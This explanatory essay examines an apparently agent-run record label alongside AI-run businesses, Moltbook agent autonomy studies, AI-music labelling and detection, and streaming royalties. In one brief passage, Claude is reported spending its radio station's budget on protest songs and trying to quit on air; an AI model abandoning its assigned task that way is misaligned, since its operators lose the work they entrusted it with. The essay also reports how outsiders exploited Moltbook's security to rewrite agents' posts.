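Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini. The timing makes it a good guide to what agents could do when Clanker's email arrived. People made and served the coffee, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. This paperwork is harder than any Clanker is known to have done.

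Stocking the café went worse. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) repeats Andon Labs' account that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

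Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed much of this on the context window, saying that the model ordered items again once the old order had dropped out of the text available to it. That explains the repeated orders better than it explains the eggs, which look like a failure to connect two facts about the kitchen.

By May the café had taken in $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000. Landymore treats the needless supplies as the main reason the money ran down. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs, which is more likely, since gloves and napkins are cheap. But setup costs cannot explain the café's trouble six months later. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. On many days the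 fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

In a test closer to the music business, Andon Labs gave Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok $20 each and told them to develop a radio personality and make a profit. Each model controlled its station's music library, schedule, money and contact with listeners. Barrett Media (2026) reports that the four stations had earned a few hundred dollars between them after about six months. Gemini's station got the only real sponsorship, worth $45. Claude spent its station's budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

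The stations stayed on the air, and the agents talked to the public, chose music and looked for sponsors. Andon Labs supplied the stations and the starting money. The agents failed mainly at finding people willing to pay and at keeping the programming consistent. A label that wanted a week of publicity would need much less income and consistency.

Claw-fm, the radio station for agents' music that MusicRadar described, also relies on people to set up the agents. A user installs the agent, writes its instructions for making music and creates a cryptocurrency wallet, according to AI Musicpreneur. The agent can then submit tracks around the clock, and its owner gets 75% of the payments.

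### From May to December

Agents improved a lot in the months after Clanker's email. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model succeeded on 41.3% at its high-effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

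That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and Clanker's email came about halfway through, so the November score can't show what the label's agent could do in May. The café and the shop are better evidence for that spring. They suggest an agent that could handle correspondence, permits and web pages but needed supervision over months.

By December, someone starting a similar label would have had better models and more convenient software. In September Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. Slashdot quotes a description of Pion as an agent for running any company "fully autonomously", with email, phone, banking and a browser. Andon Labs' own shop was losing money at the time, so "fully autonomously" is better read as an ambition.

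The index also measures freelance projects, which have a brief and a finished product and which the agent doesn't need to remember afterwards. Running a label's office requires keeping track of earlier commitments, such as a promise made to a journalist a month before. An agent could do well on freelance projects and still place the same office order twice.

### Twenty steps in a row

Small error rates matter more in long jobs. Suppose that releasing the album takes twenty steps, such as uploading the recordings, putting the right date on the website and sending each journalist a working link. If every step has to succeed, each succeeds with probability p, and a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the whole release succeeds with probability p²⁰.

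An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step release about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% a step, that rises to about 82%. At the lower rate, an agent that seems excellent on a single step would still fail to complete almost two releases in three.

Checking changes the result because a failed step no longer has to ruin the release. Say the agent checks each step, notices a failure with probability d and tries once more, with the same chance of success as before. The chance that a step ends well is then

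q = p + (1 − p) × d × p.

If the agent notices 80% of its failures and retries each of those steps once, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and the chance of completing all twenty steps rises from 36% to 79%.

| Failures that the check catches | All 20 steps succeed, at 95% a step | All 20 steps succeed, at 99% a step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| Four in five | 79% | 96% |
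| All | 95% | 99.8% |

For an agent that makes a mistake on one step in twenty, a good check helps almost as much as a much better model. Some checks are easy to automate. The agent can open the preview link to see whether it works, or compare the date on the website with the one in its plan. It can repeat these checks at each heartbeat, every half hour.

The calculation is too optimistic in one way, because a model's errors often aren't independent. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. Looking again didn't help, because the same model made the same mistake with the same picture. A useful check has to bring in something new, such as a test of the actual link, a different model or a person. Andon Labs' reminder about the attendance policy was a check by a person, but it would count in the agent's favour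 in any table of finished tasks.

An agent also can't undo some steps. It can correct a wrong date on its website, but it can't take back an email that gave a journalist that date.

But an agent can also make many mistakes in publicity and still succeed, because a label needs only one journalist to write about it, whereas a café needs bread every morning. If Clanker's agent sent fifty emails and garbled forty of them, the public would probably have heard only about one of the good ones. The campaign that reporters saw could therefore have been run by a fairly unreliable agent or by a careful person.

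### Acting unprompted and having no operator

An agent on a timer can pick a journalist, write an email and answer the reply while its operator is asleep.

The agent still has an operator, who can rewrite its memory files or delete it at any time. Andon Labs gave Luna far more help than this. A small online label could manage with far less because it has no lease, staff or fridge, though someone still has to pay its running costs.

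An agent might in principle pay for itself by collecting income in a cryptocurrency wallet and spending it on a rented server and access to a model. The businesses that agents ran in 2026 give little reason to think that Clanker's agent did. Luna's shop earned far less than its model cost, Mona's café often failed to cover its model costs, and four radio stations together made a few hundred dollars in half a year. A label with no reported sales would have needed someone to pay for its agent, even if that person never read the emails it sent.

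## Releasing an album to AI agents before people

The label's first listeners, like its staff, were supposed to be software. A label can release a record to agents by putting the files online and posting the link where agents will find it. An agent that follows the link can download the tracks, write about them and reply to what other agents write. Neither Simpson nor Cross says whether Clanker did it this way.

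According to Cross, bots were writing reviews of the album, but nobody seems to have quoted any. If the bots posted them on Moltbook, some probably survive. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the site, dating from its launch to 15 June, a period that includes the week when agents had the album. The collection holds about 92% of the posts that Moltbook had counted by early June but only about 58% of the comments. Searching it for CWA could turn up reviews, but finding none wouldn't prove that there weren't any. Nobody seems to have published such a search.

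### How an agent joins Moltbook

Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr founded Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. It works much like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of communities, called "submolts". Schlicht said he had not written a line of its code because an AI did it.

Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how an agent joined in the first week:

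1. The owner sends the agent a link to a file of instructions.
2. The agent follows the instructions, registers an account and passes a "claim link" back to the owner.
3. The owner posts a tweet to confirm that the agent is theirs.
4. The agent adds Moltbook to its list of regular jobs. Every four hours or more, it fetches fresh instructions from the site and follows them.

An agent set to check Moltbook every four hours would have done so up to 48 times between midnight on 7 May and midnight on 15 May, so it had many chances to notice a new album.

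A copy of the joining instructions on LM Studio's website adds a step for the owner, who must confirm an email address before posting the tweet. An agent therefore can't register without a human's help. Lai and colleagues found an owner's X (formerly Twitter) handle on 97% of the agents' profiles. When they looked up 1,494 of these handles in August, 213 of the accounts had been suspended, renamed or deleted.

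Moltbook was famous for about two weeks, mostly because agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness and founding a religion about crustaceans. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) reports that Meta bought the site on 10 March. The founders joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Within days, new terms made users responsible for whatever their agents did, Digital Today reports.

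The site kept growing under Meta. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026), revised in October, counts more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. In the *Observatory Archive*, 64.1% of posts related to cryptocurrency, so a hip-hop record would have competed mostly with posts on that subject.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

According to early headlines, Moltbook had 1.5 million agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the security company found the site's database unprotected on 31 January and could see that about 17,000 people owned the agents, or one person for every 88 agents. The site did not effectively limit how many agents a person could register, and it could not check whether an "agent" was AI.

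The hole also let outsiders rewrite agents' posts, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one. A post from January could therefore have come from almost anyone, whatever name was on it. Moltbook closed the hole within hours, long before the CWA album.

The ratio of 88 agents to 1 owner is an average, so a few people with very large numbers of agents could produce it even if most owners had only one. It counts the people who could switch the agents off, who didn't necessarily write the agents' posts. Someone with 88 agents would have trouble writing for all of them by hand. Most registered agents also seem to have done nothing, since Garcia's count of active agents in October was only about an eighth of the number registered in January.

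If one person can own 88 agents, 88 enthusiastic reviews of a Clanker record may reflect just one person's opinion of it or wish to sell it.

### Telling agents from people by the clock

To find out how many agents were acting alone, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at when they posted. An agent that checks the site on a timer should post at fairly even intervals. People give orders when they feel like it, so an agent that waits for them should post unevenly. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap:

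CoV = σ / μ

Li treated agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Three invented agents show how the measure works.

| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average gap | CoV | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 4, 3 | 4.0 | 0.16 | Autonomous |
| 0.2, 0.3, 11, 0.5, 8 | 4.0 | 1.15 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 28, 4, 4 | 8.8 | 1.09 | Human-influenced |

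In the site's first two weeks, 9,838 agents posted at least five times. By Li's measure, 15.3% of them were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of agents had posted too little to classify.

This method could misclassify the agent in the last row of the table. The agent may be running on a four-hour timer without human intervention and have found nothing worth posting for a day, but Li's threshold would still count it as influenced by a person.

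Being selective about when to post has a similar effect. Suppose an agent checks the site at exactly regular intervals and posts at each check with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The CoV of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its checks would have a CoV of 0.71, which would put it in the middle group. To be classified as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

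Moltbook also went offline for 44 hours of that fortnight, according to Li. If the outage counted as a gap between posts, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score just over 1.0. The 15.3% figure is therefore probably too low an estimate of how many agents ran by themselves. Li acknowledges that the method can also overcount them, since a person can be behind an agent that posts regularly.

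The outage is Li's main evidence that the method works. When the site returned, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that the human-operated ones came back first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, saying that the regular agents came back first because they needed no help from their owners. Even if the first account is correct, a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention that day, not that the owner wrote the posts.

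*The Moltbook Illusion* is more convincing about the posts that made the site famous. Li traced each of six sensations, including the crustacean religion and the manifestos against humanity, to the first agent that posted about it. None began with an agent that clearly ran on a timer. The Next Web reports that people exploited the site's weak security to stage one that Li had left undecided, a call for agents to invent a secret language.

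### A much lower estimate

*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about roughly the same weeks. It estimates that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree and that most of the others were fully autonomous. The estimate is based on posting patterns and what owners disclosed in their agents' profiles. It covers 4,217 agents and excludes automated token spam, which made up 58% of the posts.

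This figure is probably too low because it relies on disclosure, and an owner who secretly writes an agent's posts is unlikely to mention it in the profile. Removing the spam may also have removed many of the accounts that people were using most heavily. The share of agents under human direction could lie between the two estimates or somewhat outside them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers the site's first two months, gives no estimate because Moltbook never verified which agents were genuine.

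*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) used timestamps accurate to a fraction of a second to identify three agents on Moltbook whose activity no person could have produced by hand. So some agents there did post by themselves, though three cases don't show how common this was.

The agents may still have been following someone's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes them as closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors, because people write the agents' standing instructions.

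Lai and colleagues surveyed agents' owners, and 50 of the 53 who answered had changed their agent's setup at some point. About two-thirds made changes at least weekly, and more than half had given the agent their own material to draw on. These people owned unusually distinctive agents and were willing to fill in a questionnaire, so the typical owner is probably less involved. In interviews, one owner who used an agent to promote his business "didn't really care too much about what it was saying", provided that it earned votes and didn't get flagged as spam. His agent described the strategy as fixed and the execution as its own.

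That agent wrote its own posts, so it was autonomous in one sense, but its owner had decided what they were for. A bot that reviewed CWA because its owner had told it to review new music would be just as hard to classify, which is why the estimates differ so much.

### What the bots' discussion would have looked like

Cross's first post said the agents could "discuss" the music, and the quotation marks were apt because Moltbook has had plenty of comments but little conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes its early activity as mostly agents reacting to the same thing rather than to each other. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks.

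The comments were also fairly similar. Lai and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the texts were. On their scale, identical texts score 0 and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Reddit posts by the same person in a week were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.49 for Moltbook posts by the same agent. The agents also became more repetitive over their first few weeks. In the survey, 63.5% of owners said they often or very often saw different agents make the same point.

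An artist who owned one of the more original agents advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI". CWA's album is apparently about resentful robots, which is one of the worst subjects for getting an original response.

The most likely result of releasing the album on Moltbook is many short, separate and fairly similar comments. Even a large number of them wouldn't mean much, because four accounts that Li attributes to a single operator produced about 32% of all comments in the site's first days. When several of those accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

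### Claw-fm, where agents are the musicians

Claw-fm was the closest thing to Clanker's release that reporters could listen to. A developer known only as Ben launched the station in February 2026, a week or two after Moltbook, and it grew out of the same circle of agents and their owners.

An agent submits music using a skill file that connects it to song generators. It can start with free tools, or use paid services if its owner supplies the keys. The finished track joins a 24-hour rotation. MusicRadar's reporter found that a listener might hear a minute of odd electronica with a title resembling a random string of characters, or something that sounded much more human.

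Listeners tip in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar. Of each payment, 75% goes to the artist, 20% to a pool that the station shares out by number of plays, and 5% to the station. If an agent's tracks earn D dollars directly, the whole station takes in T dollars, and the agent has n of the station's N plays, the agent's income is

0.75 × D + 0.20 × T × (n / N).

Suppose listeners pay $100 in a week, including $10 for one agent's tracks, and those tracks get 5% of the plays. The agent earns $7.50 directly and $1 from the pool, for a total of $8.50. Sharing the pool by plays rewards anyone who can inflate the count, a well-known problem on human streaming services.

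The station's website says the 75% goes "to the artist", which in practice means the agent's owner. Wieduwilt's *CLAW·FM launches the first radio station* describes the station as having zero human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with an owner collecting the pay.

Unlike Claw-fm, Clanker plans to have agents as its audience. A platform called moltdj is closer to this plan. According to a summary of Novikov's *moltdj*, the platform has more than 1,500 tracks by over 100 agents, which can follow and tip one another.

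An audience made up only of agents has no income except what people or other agents give it. If agents passed their money around as tips on Claw-fm, the station would keep 5% each time, and less than half would be left after 14 rounds. Agents could keep such a music business going only if someone outside it kept adding money, and in 2026 that was usually the agents' owners.

### Whether an agent can hear an album

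Many language models work only with text. An agent built on one of these can't listen to an album, but it can read the title, track list, lyrics and other agents' comments, and it could write a confident review from those alone.

Agents can sometimes work around this by finding another program to help. Willison mentions an agent on OpenClaw that received a voice message, converted the file to another format and sent it to a transcription service, apparently without anyone explaining how. The same approach would give an agent most of the words on a CWA track, but not the beat, the voices or the timing of the jokes.

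Other models process audio directly. An encoder like the ones in song generators compresses the recording, and the language model processes the result along with the text of the request. Lei and colleagues used one of these models, Gemini, to rate songs. An agent with access to such a model could process the entire album.

| What the agent receives | What it can judge | What it has to guess |
|---|---|---|
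| A post announcing the album | The title and the joke about N.W.A | Everything on the record |
| The lyrics, or a transcript of them | Rhymes, jokes and subject matter | The voices, the beat and the production |
| The recordings, through a model that takes in sound | Potentially all of it | Whatever the model fails to pick up from the sound |

A model that can take in sound may not make much use of it. Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Really Listening?*, examined MuChoMusic, a widely used multiple-choice test about pieces of music. Each question has four answers, so guessing gets 25%. Language models that received only the text of the questions scored up to 56.4%, as good as or better than most of the models that had the music. Audio models also scored well above chance when the researchers replaced the music with random noise.

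The wording of the questions evidently revealed a lot about the answers. If a question mentions a distorted guitar, a model can rule out the answer about a string quartet without hearing the music. Zang and colleagues then wrote more tempting wrong answers that would be hard to rule out from the text alone. On the revised test, the text-only models fell to chance, and the audio models did much worse with noise than with music. This suggests that the audio models were getting some information from the sound, but that the original test made it hard to tell how much.

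Audio models have had more than a year to improve since then, but the lesson about the questions still applies, because a better model also guesses better. A review praising CWA's "hard-hitting drums and snarling delivery" would be a safe guess about any N.W.A parody.

A label could use a fairly simple test to check whether the agents' reviews reflected the music. It could give half the agents the real recordings and the other half the same titles and lyrics with different music, then ask someone who didn't know which agents had received which version to match each review to the music. If the matches were no better than chance, the agents had been reviewing the titles and lyrics. Nothing reported about Clanker suggests that it tried this, and a label interested mainly in headlines would have had no reason to.

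Even a successful match would show only that the agents had used information from the sound, not that they had enjoyed the record or experienced anything.

### Keeping people out

To give agents a week of exclusive access, the label also had to stop people from listening. It treated this as a joke, using a CAPTCHA that led to an insult, but a system that actually keeps people out is difficult to build.

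An ordinary CAPTCHA depends on a task that is easy for people and hard for software. Such tasks are running out, and Lewis writes that AI agents can now defeat every type of CAPTCHA in recent evaluations. A test for agents needs the reverse. Millions of tasks are easy for software and hard for people, but people can use computers to do them.

Moltter, another social network for agents, uses an arithmetic test. Its joining instructions, on the skill-sharing site ClawHub, give the example of 4,521 × 7,843 with a sample answer of 35,462,203, which is 4,000 too high. A person with a calculator could also pass the test. Moltter then asks the agent to send a link to its human, who has to confirm an email address.

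Moltbook also requires agents to pass a test before they can post. 10a Labs found that the test didn't keep people out, and recorded spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Posting that fast requires software, but a person presumably decided to run it.

A harder sum or a shorter time limit would not solve this. Passing a test shows, at best, that software was answering at that moment, not whether it came by itself or a person sent it. If a journalist asked an agent to fetch the CWA album and a fan's agent found it overnight, both visitors would be agents, and the label's website could not distinguish them.

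A log of an account's behaviour over months would be better evidence than a single test, because it could show the kind of timing that Lewis used to identify three agents. But a label would still only learn how the account usually behaves, and wouldn't know who would be listening to the album.

Some designers have stopped trying to keep humans out of spaces built for AI agents. In August 2026, the writer Rheingold (2026) shared the welcome notice of a forum for AI agents that requires no login and identifies each member by a cryptographic key. According to the notice, nothing prevents human visitors from posting by hand, because "the walls are an invitation, not a fence".

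Clanker could invite agents to listen first, but it could hardly have kept people from listening too. An agent that downloads an album saves it to a computer that its owner controls, so the owner can play it.

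## How a record reaches streaming services and earns money

Opening the album to people may have only required removing the CAPTCHA from the website. Getting it onto Spotify or Apple Music is harder because the big streaming services normally take a small label's recordings through a distributor, such as the well-known CD Baby, DistroKid or Amuse. The distributor delivers the recordings and passes the income back to the label. Neither Simpson nor Cross names a distributor for Clanker Records, so the rest of this section describes the usual route, which the label may not have taken.

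### From the finished files to a listener

Using a distributor mostly involves filling in web forms, and an AI agent with a browser could complete many of them. But some forms ask for a person's or company's details, and an agent has none of its own.

| Step | What an agent could do | What still takes a person or company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Fill in the form and tick the box | Someone who can legally make a contract has to accept the terms |
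| Identity and tax | Copy the details into the form | The name, tax details and any identity document have to belong to somebody |
| Describing the record | Upload the tracks and cover, and enter titles, credits and a release date | Nothing |
| Delivery | Nothing, because the distributor's software sends the files | Nothing from the label |
| Checks | Answer routine questions | The account holder, if anyone doubts who is uploading |
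| Publication | Check that the album has appeared and announce it | Nothing |
| Payment | Read the sales reports | A bank or payment account in somebody's name |

Clanker would need a human operator for the first two steps and the last. A company could hold the account instead of a person, but people would have had to set up the company.

Streaming services use the description of a record, or metadata, to work out whom to pay. Each recording needs an ISRC, a 12-character code that identifies it wherever people play it, and the album needs a barcode number. CWA's thirteen tracks would need thirteen ISRCs and one barcode number. A distributor can usually supply both.

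Distributors and streaming services also run "know your customer" checks, a banking term for verifying a client's identity. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) lists these among the industry's defences against fake streams. The checks can establish whose name is on an account, but not who decides what to upload. A person could open an account, give an AI agent the password and never look at it again.

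A Spotify listing would therefore be good evidence that Clanker Records has an operator, since a distributor would probably have that person's or company's details on file. It would reveal almost nothing about who chose the songs. Clanker Records apparently has no listing, which leaves both questions open. A label can avoid distributors by selling downloads for cryptocurrency on its own website, though few people would find the record there.

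### The rules at four services

Spotify accepts AI music and says it pays royalties based on how much people listen, whatever tools the artist used. Since 16 April 2026, about a month before CWA's human release date, artists have been able to add AI Credits, which show listeners whether AI contributed to the vocals, lyrics or production. Artists add the credits through their label or distributor, but not every distributor offers them, so a track without a credit may still be entirely AI.

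Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026) reported on 11 August that Spotify was also introducing an "AI Persona" badge for artists who don't exist as real people. Artists can declare themselves, and Spotify's reviewers also look for profiles whose names and pictures seem to show photorealistic invented people, starting with acts above a certain audience size. Spotify doesn't recommend these acts' music by default, although people who follow AI Personas may still get it in their recommendations.

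Clankers With Attitude (CWA) might not receive Spotify's AI Persona badge, because Spotify designed it for acts that could pass as human, and a cartoon robot as a profile picture would make clear that CWA is not a human group. The label could still declare CWA an AI Persona, but the group would then lose most recommendations. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reports that AI acts were not eligible for the separate verified-artist badge when Spotify launched it in April, so CWA would have been unlikely to get that one.

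Spotify also forbids cloning an artist's voice without permission. Rapping in the general style of N.W.A wouldn't break that rule, but generating new verses in the voice of one of its members would.

Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026) reports that by 20 October Spotify had labelled thousands of profiles and taken more than 50 million tracks of "slop" and spam out of recommendations. The 75 million in the headline is an older figure, which Spotify gave in September 2025 for the previous twelve months. Spotify finds spam by combining signals that include upload patterns, listeners' feedback and outside detection tools. It considers AI detection too limited to use alone.

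Deezer relies much more on detection. It runs its own detector, tags albums that contain fully AI-generated music, and keeps those tracks out of recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) sets out a tougher rule added in July 2026. Deezer will remove AI tracks used for streaming fraud and AI tracks that nobody has streamed for six months. If CWA's album reached Deezer on 15 May and nobody played it, it became due for removal in mid-November.

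Deezer's listeners will soon be able to hide fully AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from their search results, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer's chief executive said in mid-November that the filter would arrive the following month, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). It won't affect tracks made with only some help from AI, which are harder to detect.

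Apple Music asks labels and distributors to disclose the use of AI. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* describes four "transparency tags", for the recording, the composition, the artwork and the video. Labels and distributors could use the tags as soon as Apple announced them, and will have to use them on new music in future. If Clanker's account of how it makes its releases is true, CWA's album needs the tags for the recording, the composition and the artwork.

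Bandcamp, where fans buy music from artists, is the strictest of the four. It bans music made wholly or in substantial part by AI and asks users to report violations, according to Briefly's *Apple Music doesn't want to trick you with AI songs*. Bandcamp would otherwise have suited Clanker well, because artists can upload their music without a distributor.

### The labels of July 2026

These differences mean the same song can carry a warning on one service and none on another. On 10 July 2026, several music organizations proposed a common system of two voluntary labels. They included IFPI, which represents more than 8,000 record companies worldwide, and its US counterpart, the RIAA. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines the two labels.

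A track is "AI-Generated" if generative AI made all or the primary portion of the recording's creative elements. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI music is already here* includes tracks with lead vocals or key instrumental performances by AI in this group, and Inquirer's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* gives the example of a track generated entirely from prompts. A track is "AI-Assisted" if humans substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements. The proposed icons are a capital "AI" for AI-Generated tracks and a lower-case "ai" for AI-Assisted ones, according to the Smithsonian article.

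If Clanker Records described CWA's album truthfully, it would be classed as "AI-Generated". Many albums with a person in charge would be too, as some possible ways of making a CWA track show.

| How the track was made | Label that fits |
|---|---|
| An agent wrote the lyrics and a song generator made the recording | AI-Generated |
| A person wrote every word, generated ten takes and picked the funniest | AI-Generated |
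| A person rapped over a backing track from a song generator | AI-Generated, because the main instruments are AI |
| People rapped and played, and AI added some backing vocals | AI-Assisted |
| People rapped and played lyrics that a language model wrote | Neither, because the labels don't cover lyrics |

The labels also leave out compositions, videos and cover art for now, so they cover less than Apple's tags. They don't show who ran the record label, chose the takes or wrote to the press.

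Voluntary disclosure works best when uploaders have no reason to hide their use of AI. Someone uploading AI tracks to collect money from fake plays has little reason to disclose it, whereas Clanker, which claims to be a record label without humans, would probably want the disclosure to be prominent.

In a second survey of 9,000 people by Ipsos, which Deezer published in November 2026, 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. About 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, while 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to create a full track with little human involvement.

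### What Deezer's detector can find

Deezer's detector looks for small artifacts that song generators leave in the sound, so it doesn't depend on anyone being honest about how a track was made. People usually can't hear these artifacts, and they rarely occur in real recordings. Many of them probably come from the decoder, the part of a generator that produces the final sound of every song. The patterns differ between generators, so the detector can also identify which one made a track.

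Deezer can learn to recognize music from a new generator once it has enough examples of that generator's output. It also reports progress on recognizing music from generators it has no examples of, which is harder.

According to Deezer, the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arrived in a day, it would miss about 180 of the AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine of the human ones. Deezer tags albums rather than individual tracks to reduce errors further.

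A scan of CWA's album could therefore identify the software that made the recordings, which reporters couldn't do. It could also cast doubt on even the label's claim to have no human performers. If the detector found no AI in any of the thirteen tracks, people might well have performed them. That conclusion wouldn't be certain, because the detector's errors on an album tend to occur together. If one track came from a generator that the detector can't recognize, the other twelve probably did too.

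Finding AI-generated audio in all thirteen tracks would not show whether humans were involved in making or releasing them. An AI agent could send Suno the same prompt that a person might type into its website, and both recordings would contain the same kind of artifacts. Examining the sound cannot show who requested a track, who chose it over other takes, or whether anyone listened before uploading it.

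The detector would also have trouble with a record made partly by people. A song with a human rapper over an AI backing track would count as "AI-Generated" under the July definitions, but Deezer's tag is for fully AI-generated music. Its chief executive admits that songs mixing human and AI work are harder to detect.

### Ninety thousand tracks a day

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on how much AI music reaches a streaming service. StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads* gives the earlier figures.

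| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of daily uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | Almost 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days |

The last two rows are nearly identical, so either growth levelled off over the summer or Deezer reused its June numbers. If the tracks average three minutes, the 90,000 AI tracks that arrive each day would take about 187 days to play, and CWA's thirteen would be easy to overlook. IFPI notes that Apple Music receives many AI tracks too, and has said that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI.

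Some distributors evidently accept a great deal of AI music, or it wouldn't get this far.

Deezer's totals don't quite match its daily rates. It detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and, according to Wendel, more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves more than 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day. Deezer may have found some of these in its existing catalogue rather than among new uploads.

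Fully AI-generated tracks get between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. As of October 2026, Deezer had not published a fraud figure for 2026. If the 2025 figure still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Listening is low partly because Deezer's rules keep these tracks out of its recommendations, so people have to find them some other way.

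Most fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 were apparently of music that the detector classified as human-made, even though 85% of streams of AI tracks are fake. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams that year were fraudulent. If AI tracks received 1% to 3% of all streams, their fake streams would equal 0.85% to 2.55% of the total. That is between about a tenth and a third of all the fraud, assuming that AI's share of streams was similar in 2025.

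AI tracks have nevertheless spread widely. In the November survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then examined the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had switched to it from other services in October, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. The groups differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how many people are mistaken. A large library can also easily include one AI track by chance. If only one track in a thousand were AI-generated and people chose at random, a library of about 840 tracks would have a 57% chance of including one.

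### A hundred thousand streams for $200

Most streaming services don't pay a fixed price per play. They put a share of their income from subscriptions and advertising into a pool each month and divide it according to streams. In its simplest form, the formula for the recordings is

payout = royalty pool × (label's streams / all streams).

Suppose the pool is $1 million, people play 500 million tracks in the month, and 100,000 of those plays are of CWA. The label's share is 0.02%, so it earns

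$1,000,000 × (100,000 / 500,000,000) = $200.

That is a fifth of a cent per stream, before the distributor takes any fee. Real services have separate pools for different countries and subscription types, and they pay songwriters separately. Deezer also gives more weight to artists with an established audience, which wouldn't help a new act.

Since 2024, a track on Spotify has earned nothing for its recording unless it has had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. The minimum applies to each track, which matters a lot for an obscure album. If CWA's album got 10,000 streams in a year, spread evenly over its thirteen tracks, each would have about 769 and the label would earn nothing. If the first track got 4,000 streams and the other twelve got 500 each, only the first would count. At a fifth of a cent per stream, the label would make $8, compared with $20 without the minimum.

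Whoever pays for Clanker's agent is probably not getting the money back from streaming, even though the costs are small. A distributor that charged $25 a year would use up the income from 12,500 streams. If the agent's language model cost $50 a month, it would take another 300,000 streams a year to pay for it. If the label had that many listeners, there would probably be more evidence of them than a few news stories.

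### When the listeners are bots

People can get a larger share of a streaming service's pool by inflating their play counts, as they can with Claw-fm's pool. The law firm Venable (2026) points out that this money comes from legitimate creators. The formula gives the size of their loss.

If bots play one fraudster's tracks 5 million times in the same month, the pool stays at $1 million but is split across 505 million streams. The fraudster gets about $9,901. CWA's 100,000 genuine streams earn $198.02 instead of $200, and every other label also loses about 1%. Nobody is likely to notice a loss of $1.98, but the losses add up to the fraudster's $9,901.

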